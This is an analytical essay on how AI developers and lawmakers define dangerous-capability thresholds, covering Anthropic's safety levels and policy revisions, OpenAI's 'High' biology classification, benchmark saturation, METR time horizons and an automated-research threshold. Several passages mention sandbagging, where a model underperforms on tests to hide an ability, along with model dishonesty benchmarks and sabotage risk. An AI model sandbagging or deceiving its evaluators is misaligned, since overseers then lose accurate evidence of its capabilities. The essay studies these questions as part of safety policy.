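Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that lawmakers choose measures of computing power because they are easier to administer than tests of ability and let companies predict whether a rule will apply to them. But these measures can go out of date. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer while answering, so the computing power used in the first stage has become a poorer guide to ability. A small model trained on specialised data may also be dangerous in one field despite modest general abilities. The lower American limit for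 biological models partly addressed this problem.

Brundage and colleagues instead decide which companies need audits by counting a model as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best. Like Pintner and Paterson's lowest 3 percent, this group will never be empty, even if no model in it is dangerous. That works for deciding where to send auditors, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model is safe.

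### How many developers used fixed scores

The table sorts these schemes by how they define a level and by what any fixed number decides.

| Scheme | What defines the level | What the fixed number decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2023, misuse | Described ability | No fixed number |
| Anthropic 2023, self-replication | Share of tasks passed | The level itself |
| OpenAI | Described ability | When to look more closely |
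| Google DeepMind | Described ability | No fixed number in the definition |
| Magic | Described ability | When full testing must begin |
| "Levels of AGI" | Rank among skilled adults | The level itself |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Which duties are presumed to apply |

Fixed scores therefore rarely defined a dangerous capability. Of the twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine had capability thresholds by December 2025. Eight of these, including Magic, described the dangerous abilities in words. The ninth, xAI, set numerical limits for release. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark that pressures models to lie. These limits apply to a model's behavior rather than its capability, since a model that can explain how to make a weapon can meet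 the first limit by refusing to answer. Anthropic did use a score to define a capability level, its self-replication threshold, which lasted thirteen months.

Potential harm is a better basis for setting a threshold than rank. A model that matches the median skilled chess player has the same percentile as one that matches the median skilled virologist, but only the second might be dangerous. A developer can justify a biological threshold on the grounds that a model above it could enable people with little training to make a weapon. But the developer still needs evidence that a model with a certain score gives people that much help, just as Terman needed evidence about how people with a certain IQ managed in life.

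Anthropic's biological threshold of 2024 depends on how much more people with a basic scientific education, enough money and up to a year could achieve with the model than with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison is difficult in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. Instead, it kept a list of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with organizations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is sensible if the list would show attackers where a model could help them most, but it prevents the kind of check that Wallin made in Iowa, where he could test farmers against the limit of twelve because psychologists had published it.

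## 2025: models reach the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. It withheld some test results as sensitive but published enough scores and cutoffs for outsiders to follow much of the decision.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's own tests covered only biological weapons, and it relied on partners for the rest.

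### From scores to safeguards

The most realistic test was a trial with human participants, which Anthropic described in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's safety tests. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, about two and a half times as much.

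Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with so few participants. If one of the nine people in the internet group had scored 27 points lower, the group's average would have fallen from 25 percent to 22, and the ratio would have risen to 2.9.

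Anthropic attributed the two ratios to its threat analysis but did not publish the calculation. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent, an impossible score if the maximum is 100 percent. A ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the internet group had averaged more than 36 percent, even perfect plans could not have exceeded 2.8 times that average, and the test would have cleared every model.

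The table compares this result with those of the other tests that had a stated cutoff.

| Test | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the internet group's score | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Safe below 50%, over the threshold above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the average for expert virologists | Above the cutoff |
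| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Complete success with at least one of ten pathogens | No success |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

The results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the two lines on the other. On the questions about biological weapons, it did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The virology questions with images were no longer informative, because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them.

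Anthropic used judgement to weigh these results, much as Joseph Smith's lawyers wanted judges to weigh his IQ scores. It also had opinions from experts who had questioned the model without a fixed cutoff. Deloitte's experts saw a substantially higher risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored 55 and 64 percent on the two virology tasks, in the range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold and left it under ASL-2.

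The scores were only part of the reason for protecting Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 to give its next most advanced model stronger safeguards, so that it could practise using them before they became necessary. Anthropic's policy also put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. In a footnote to the policy, the company anticipated a long period when it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. A different score on any one test would therefore probably not have changed the decision.

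The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models read what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked certain information about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around these filters and exempted some vetted organisations from them. To prevent theft, it required two people to approve access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights, which are a very large file. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* adds that the company might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

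### OpenAI's first "High" model in biology

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could search the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold for biology, but classed it as High and turned on the matching safeguards.

No single test showed that ChatGPT agent had crossed a threshold. On 350 questions about problems in virology laboratories, it did no better than earlier models, all of which had beaten the human average of 40 percent. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could greatly speed up the work of people who already had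 laboratory experience, but they found wrong details that could set a moderately skilled attacker back by months.

OpenAI mainly argued that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together carry a model across. This is a sound answer to a real difficulty with dividing a continuous range, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before it may never find a step big enough to count as the crossing. But the argument does not show which model crossed, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

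Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason, in nearly the same words, for classing the reasoning version of the company's next main model as High.

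### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

Both companies acted on the possibility that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk. A simple calculation shows the case for precaution against such risks. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 99 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected loss is 99*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. The two are equal when *p* is 1 percent, so a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance is higher than that. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the developer should wait until the chance passed 50 percent.

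The calculation assumes that the safeguards work. If they prevent only half the harm, the break-even point rises to about 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that someone can estimate the probability of danger and how bad each mistake would be, which nobody can do reliably for biological weapons. But the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If a missed danger is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point is still below 5 percent.

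Taken too far, this reasoning would justify restricting almost any model, since nobody can prove that the chance of catastrophe is zero. The harm done by the safeguards limits how far it should go. Anthropic's filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, which is a nuisance for biologists. Halting the training of a promising model would be a far greater loss, so a developer would need stronger evidence of danger to justify it. The right place for a cutoff therefore depends on what happens to a model that reaches it. A person whom Goddard and his colleagues wrongly classed as feeble-minded could lose their freedom for life, so the same reasoning would have required much stronger evidence.

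### How many tasks a test needs

How much harm each mistake would do also affects where to put the cutoff on a particular test. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the developer tests it on 40 of them with a cutoff of 20. A model that can solve 45 percent of all such tasks should stay below the cutoff, but it will score 20 or more by luck about 32 percent of the time. With 400 tasks and a cutoff of 200, this happens only about 2.5 percent of the time. The standard error, which works as it does for an IQ score, falls from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5.

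On a rule-out test, the worse mistake is to clear a dangerous model. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent is dangerous, but it may score below the cutoff by chance. The developer can reduce that risk by adding tasks or lowering the cutoff.

| Mistake | Cutoff 20 of 40 | Cutoff 16 of 40 | Cutoff 200 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (the model truly solves 45%) | 32% | 79% | 2.5% |
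| Missed danger (the model truly solves 55%) | 21% | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the cutoff from 20 to 16 catches nearly all dangerous models but also flags most harmless ones. If the two kinds of model are equally common and missing a dangerous one is ten times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the lower cutoff reduces the average harm from mistakes by more than half. If both mistakes are equally bad, 20 is the better cutoff. Only adding tasks reduces both kinds of mistake, and difficult biology tasks are expensive to write.

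Many of the tests in 2025 were small. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten extremely hard questions, and it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. A model with o3's 15 percent chance on each question would get at least four right about one time in twenty, so the improvement was probably real. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model compared with o3.

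Published margins of error can also be too narrow. OpenAI calculates its margins from how much a model's results vary across repeated attempts at the same problems. It warns that this method leaves out much of the variation that would come from using different problems, which matters most when a test has few problems. A large test can have a related weakness if many of its tasks are alike. If 400 tasks consist of 40 sets of ten near-copies, a model that can solve one task in a set can probably solve all ten, so the test is hardly more informative than one with 40 tasks.

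### Errors that more tasks do not cure

If a developer tests a model badly, adding tasks can make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model could solve 55 percent of the tasks with good instructions and tools but solves only 45 percent as the developer runs it. It will score below the cutoff about 68 percent of the time with 40 tasks and 97.5 percent of the time with 400. ChatGPT agent underperformed in a similar way while SecureBio was testing it. The model stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it then scored lower than o3 on two of the tests. SecureBio noticed, but it might have missed a smaller drop in performance.

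Leaked answers usually raise scores. A model may have seen a published solution in training, or it may find one on the web and copy it. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43 percent on the questions about faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median scientist's 42 percent. After OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers, o3's score fell below the median. A leak on a test for dangerous abilities is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed danger, but it makes high scores easier to dismiss.

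A model might also do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, to hide an ability that would bring restrictions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) mentions this danger as one reason AI may need different safety practices from older industries. A prisoner facing execution has a comparable motive to do badly on an IQ test. Adding questions does not help in either case, because the prisoner or the model can fail those too.

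The most serious problem is that a test may measure knowledge when the danger depends on what people can do with it. Ho and Berg examined the biological tests that eight developers used. In one, models must find errors that the test's writers put into published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. Ho and Berg thought more highly of SecureBio's virology questions, which cover practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, but even these do not show whether a novice has the manual skill or equipment for the work.

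Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. By 2025 the best models had scored too high on most of the public tests for the results to count as evidence of low risk. Ho and Berg therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, even though they found no strong evidence that the models could help amateurs make biological weapons.

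The best way to find out whether a model helps people with laboratory work is to watch them do it with and without one. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight participants and basic biology procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But the group with only the internet did surprisingly well, so a model could not have improved the results much. That group's performance also suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than sceptics believed. Eight people are too few to settle either question, and Anthropic helped to pay for a larger study.

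### What the numbers rested on

Of the cutoffs in Anthropic's tests, the 22.1 percent on the virology questions had the clearest origin. It was the average score of expert virologists who had answered the questions for SecureBio. That does not fully justify the cutoff, because it ranks a model against experts on written questions, while the threshold concerns help for novices. Anthropic took the ratios of 2.8 and 5 from an analysis of possible harm, which is a better kind of basis, but outsiders could not check the analysis.

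xAI (2025) offered "quantitative thresholds" that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. Its limit for dangerous questions, fewer than 1 answer in 20, sounds strict until one considers an attacker who keeps trying. A model that answers 4 percent of restricted questions is within the limit. If its refusals vary at random from one attempt to the next, someone who asks 20 times has a 56 percent chance of getting at least one answer. If it always refuses the same questions, asking again achieves nothing. The limit treats these two models alike, though one is much safer than the other.

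xAI used its other limit, a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a benchmark called MASK, to guard against losing control of a model. It is hard to see what danger would begin at 50 percent, and the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI system that pursues disastrous goals of its own. If that is right, a limit of 10 percent would not help much either.

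In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, set a yellow line and a red line for each kind of risk. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one past the red line should not be developed further or released until the danger is under control. The laboratory found no model past a red line, but for biological and chemical risks it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were past the yellow line. Two lines suit uncertain evidence better than one, but the position of each still has to be justified.

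Thresholds for cyberattacks have the same weakness. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the thresholds AI companies had published and found that many had little connection to evidence about real attacks. They propose estimating the probability of each stage of an attack and updating the estimates as evidence arrives. They want thresholds to be quantitative so that developers can tell when a model is approaching one.

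### Too vague to enforce

Other critics complained of the opposite, that most thresholds were not exact enough. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored 12 frontier safety frameworks on 65 criteria it had adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues report a median score of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

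All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which does not commit them to act. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but it is unclear what would count as violating a vague one.

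SaferAI recorded whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, and the scoring involved judgement. A low score may also reflect how young the field is. But the finding about vague language does not depend on the exact scores, since anyone can read the frameworks and check whether they contain a condition that a company could clearly fail.

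xAI's framework shows why such a condition is useful even when the number is poorly chosen. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, it wrote that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the limit made no exception for programming models. The critic could hold xAI to its limit because it was a fixed rule, not a standard that the company could interpret. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was more careful and had better evidence behind it, but if the company had decided that the model was safely below the threshold, outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

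### Thresholds that do not line up

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. It dropped a later version of that promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so preparing the entire next level each time would add needless complexity. It promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. In the same revision, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for later.

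The forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning its original commitment. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company had never determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. The commitment was no longer in the policy by then, so Anthropic did not break the rules in force. The complaint is still fair, because the commitment was meant to apply at exactly this point. On 14 May Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking it. That may be true, but Anthropic had again changed what a threshold required shortly before it first applied the safeguards.

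Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise is stronger than its timing suggests. It argued that a model may reach the thresholds for different dangers at different times, whereas Terman had found no natural gaps along a single scale of intelligence. Anthropic's March 2025 policy required ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft for a model that could help novices make weapons. For a model that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, it required ASL-3 protection only against theft, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. No single level would describe a model with only the second ability, because it would need ASL-3 security but only ASL-2 safeguards against misuse.

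## 2026: tests run out and Anthropic drops its future tiers

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior AI researcher, one of its capability thresholds. But it wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later the company published a new policy that no longer used AI Safety Levels to plan for future models.

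### When every model passes

A benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are somewhere in the middle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a good model and an excellent one can both score 100 percent, and that models now improve so fast that their scores don't stay in the middle for long. The differences shrink well before scores reach 100. On the curve that test designers usually assume, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50 to 73 out of 100 would raise another's from 98 to only about 99. Chance typically shifts a score near 50 by about 5 points and a score near 98 by about 1.4 points, so testers would notice the first gain but could miss the second. Early versions of Binet's scale had the same problem with adults because they included too few hard tasks.

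Saturation is a bigger problem for a test meant to rule out danger than for one meant to rank models. Once every new model scores high, the test can no longer show that a model is safe. Ho and Berg had already pointed out that a high score never showed a model was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI responded in 2025 by adding safeguards as a precaution. Google DeepMind did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of the model's knowledge of weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

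A developer can write a harder test, but harder tests cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, says that the $100,000 price of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shocked many academics in 2024. The developer has to write the tasks and pay people to attempt them for comparison. Paying two experts $100 an hour to each attempt 100 one-hour tasks costs $20,000. If each task takes forty hours, the cost rises to $800,000.

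Developers can also ask people for their opinion. According to the same post, researchers were asked whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and they said no. People who know the job are well placed to answer, but nobody can rerun their judgement like a test, and a company's own staff have a stake in the result. Timing people at work has become harder too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once. If someone supervises four agents for an hour, it is unclear how much of the hour belongs to each task.

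Anthropic dealt with its doubts by doing part of what the threshold required without declaring it crossed. The policy required a written case about the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals only after a model crossed the threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It is much easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one than whether it could replace a junior researcher.

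### METR's longer tasks

METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, has lasted longer than most benchmarks because its tasks vary so much in length. METR times paid programmers on the tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks, its horizon is about two hours, assuming that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5.

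Models can also outgrow this measure. Suppose the longest tasks take people sixteen hours and the best model's horizon is two hours. After three doublings, the horizon would match the length of the longest tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, so that would take a year.

METR therefore extended the set in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that abilities relevant to AI research and development were becoming harder to measure. METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Some are open-ended, so no program can mark them. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored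 philosophical arguments less well than people did, Newsroom America reports.

Designing evaluations is part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result is evidence that models could not yet replace a whole research staff. It also shows that evaluators can still find tasks that the best models do badly. But METR's own employees had to judge the designs, which is slower than automatic marking and leaves more room for disagreement.

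Time horizons are better for tracking the speed of progress than for setting a cutoff. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, reanalysed the original data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of eight hours could be anything from about three and a half to eighteen hours. At one doubling every four months, models take nearly ten months to go from the bottom of that range to the top.

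Equal multiples of time are also unequal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for the models as human time increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The protection a developer gets from a tenfold safety margin below a dangerous horizon depends on where the margin falls on the scale.

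### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets around saturation by combining benchmarks. In the method that Ho and colleagues developed, a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's ability, *a*, exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, *d*:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*a* − *d*)))

The slope, *s*, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the available scores. Here is a simple case with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.

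| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 95% | 50% | 2.9 |
| C | 99.7% | 95% | 5.9 |

The easy benchmark separates A from B, and the hard one separates B from C. Because B has useful scores on both, all three models fit on one scale. When C's successors saturate the hard benchmark, Epoch can add a harder one without starting the scale over. The zero point and unit size are conventions, like the average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 on an IQ test.

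Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Suppose a legislature had then chosen 160 as a cutoff, to cover models no more than about a year behind the best. If the trend continued, the best model would score 202 two years later, and the cutoff would cover models up to three years behind. That would be right if a dangerous capability began at 160, but too broad if the legislature only wanted to single out the newest models. The Flynn effect moved people across IQ cutoffs in a similar way, but over decades. At 14 points a year, even a 3-point error in a model's score equals about two and a half months of progress.

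*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Epoch's distances between models do depend on the curve it assumes. This matters little for a fixed cutoff, which needs only the ranking, but a great deal for any threshold defined by the pace of progress.

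A single total score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a particular danger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check the answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

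### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It still defined capability thresholds in words. They covered known chemical and biological weapons, new and worse ones, AI systems with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage, and automated research. The policy replaced the lists of safeguards that had defined future tiers with a recommendation that developers whose models cross a threshold make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. For known weapons, they should argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy suggests what the argument will probably need, such as restrictions that users cannot easily get around, but lets developers argue in other ways.

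Anthropic said it could not specify far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would be enough, and that lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". This is believable, because it had repeatedly changed its tests and rules over the previous two years. The American association made a similar change in 1992, when it replaced levels of severity with descriptions of the support a person needed, and the new policy has a similar drawback. An auditor can check whether two people must approve access to a model's weights, but the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

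Thresholds written in words could still change. In February the threshold for new weapons covered models that helped expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July it defined the ability more precisely, covering models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

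### Two reasons for the change

The February rewrite also changed who the requirements apply to. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. The strong arguments are now recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that recommendation alone. In a separate list of its own plans, it promises to keep protections for known weapons at least as strong as those it gave Claude Opus 4. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and records of all its critical development work, but says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

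Anthropic attributed this change to competition. It argued that if one developer paused to make its models safe while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The difficulty of measurement justifies replacing lists of controls with arguments, but not making the requirement depend on competitors. Anthropic could have promised not to release any model past a threshold without a strong argument, whatever others did. Only the competitive reason explains why it did not. In 2023 the company had ruled out lowering a level because a competitor's model was equally dangerous. Under the new policy it may argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create, but it must explain the comparison and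 get approval from both its board and the trust that elects most of the board.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will wait until it matches their protections. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a company is under the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in that case too.

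Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic also argued for the change on the grounds that a company is less willing to declare that a threshold has been crossed if the consequences are burdensome. This fits Anthropic's conduct in 2025, when it applied manageable safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure they were necessary. If the policy had required Anthropic to stop selling the model, the company might have found the same mixed test results more reassuring.

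Critics correctly objected that Anthropic had given up a binding line. The new policy adds risk reports every three to six months, a public list of safety goals and some outside review, but Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". Karnofsky identified a real problem, but there is another way to solve it. If a company cannot be trusted to declare that it has crossed a threshold when doing so is against its interests, someone outside the company could decide.

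### A threshold for automated research

Anthropic found the threshold for automated research the hardest to pin down. The February version kept the 2024 threshold of two years' worth of progress in one year. This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

The difference is large because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to the discovery of better training methods, so that the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up discovery by a factor of only 1.4. Better methods are also only one source of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to find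 them two to three times as fast to double overall progress. On the square-root assumption, that requires four to nine times as much labour. A model could therefore meet the threshold on one reading long before meeting it on the other.

The July version sets out two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

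Anthropic revised the wording partly to settle whether the threshold is crossed when AI makes research much faster but other sources of progress decline. Suppose capabilities once rose by 14 points a year without AI's help. They would now rise by only 6 without it, but AI keeps the rate at 14. AI has more than doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but the threshold is not crossed because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress may remain steady. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

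Cotra reports that by November Anthropic had told prospective investors it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR had just investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

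The cutoff of 2 falls almost exactly in the middle of METR's range, much as 70 fell inside the range around Joseph Smith's lowest score. If the range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. The estimate had also been rising. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and one measure reached about 1.9 when the newest unreleased models were counted. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

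Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A better definition would not remove this uncertainty. But METR could report its main conclusions and disclose the removal, so outsiders learned more than they could about the decision on Opus 4.

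At the end of November Anthropic adopted a rule that doesn't depend on any such estimate. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Fourteen days is as arbitrary as any cutoff in Anthropic's earlier policies, but anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited. Anthropic must still decide which models count as frontier models.

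### Other developers and the law

No other large developer has made quite the same change. OpenAI's framework still had its High and Critical levels when the company began rewriting it in August, and Google DeepMind added levels in April. xAI's 2025 framework relied on numerical limits for its models' behaviour. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Because of the word "uniquely", a model may no longer qualify for that level once a competitor releases its equal.

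California's Senate Bill 53 lets large developers choose the capability thresholds in the frameworks they must publish. The law's own numbers mainly determine which developers are covered and what counts as a catastrophe. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic addresses compliance with such definitions in separate documents. Its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas its 2023 policy included numbers in the definition.

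The European Union's code of practice goes further by calling for measurable risk tiers and independent evaluations. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### Defining the frontier by distance from the best

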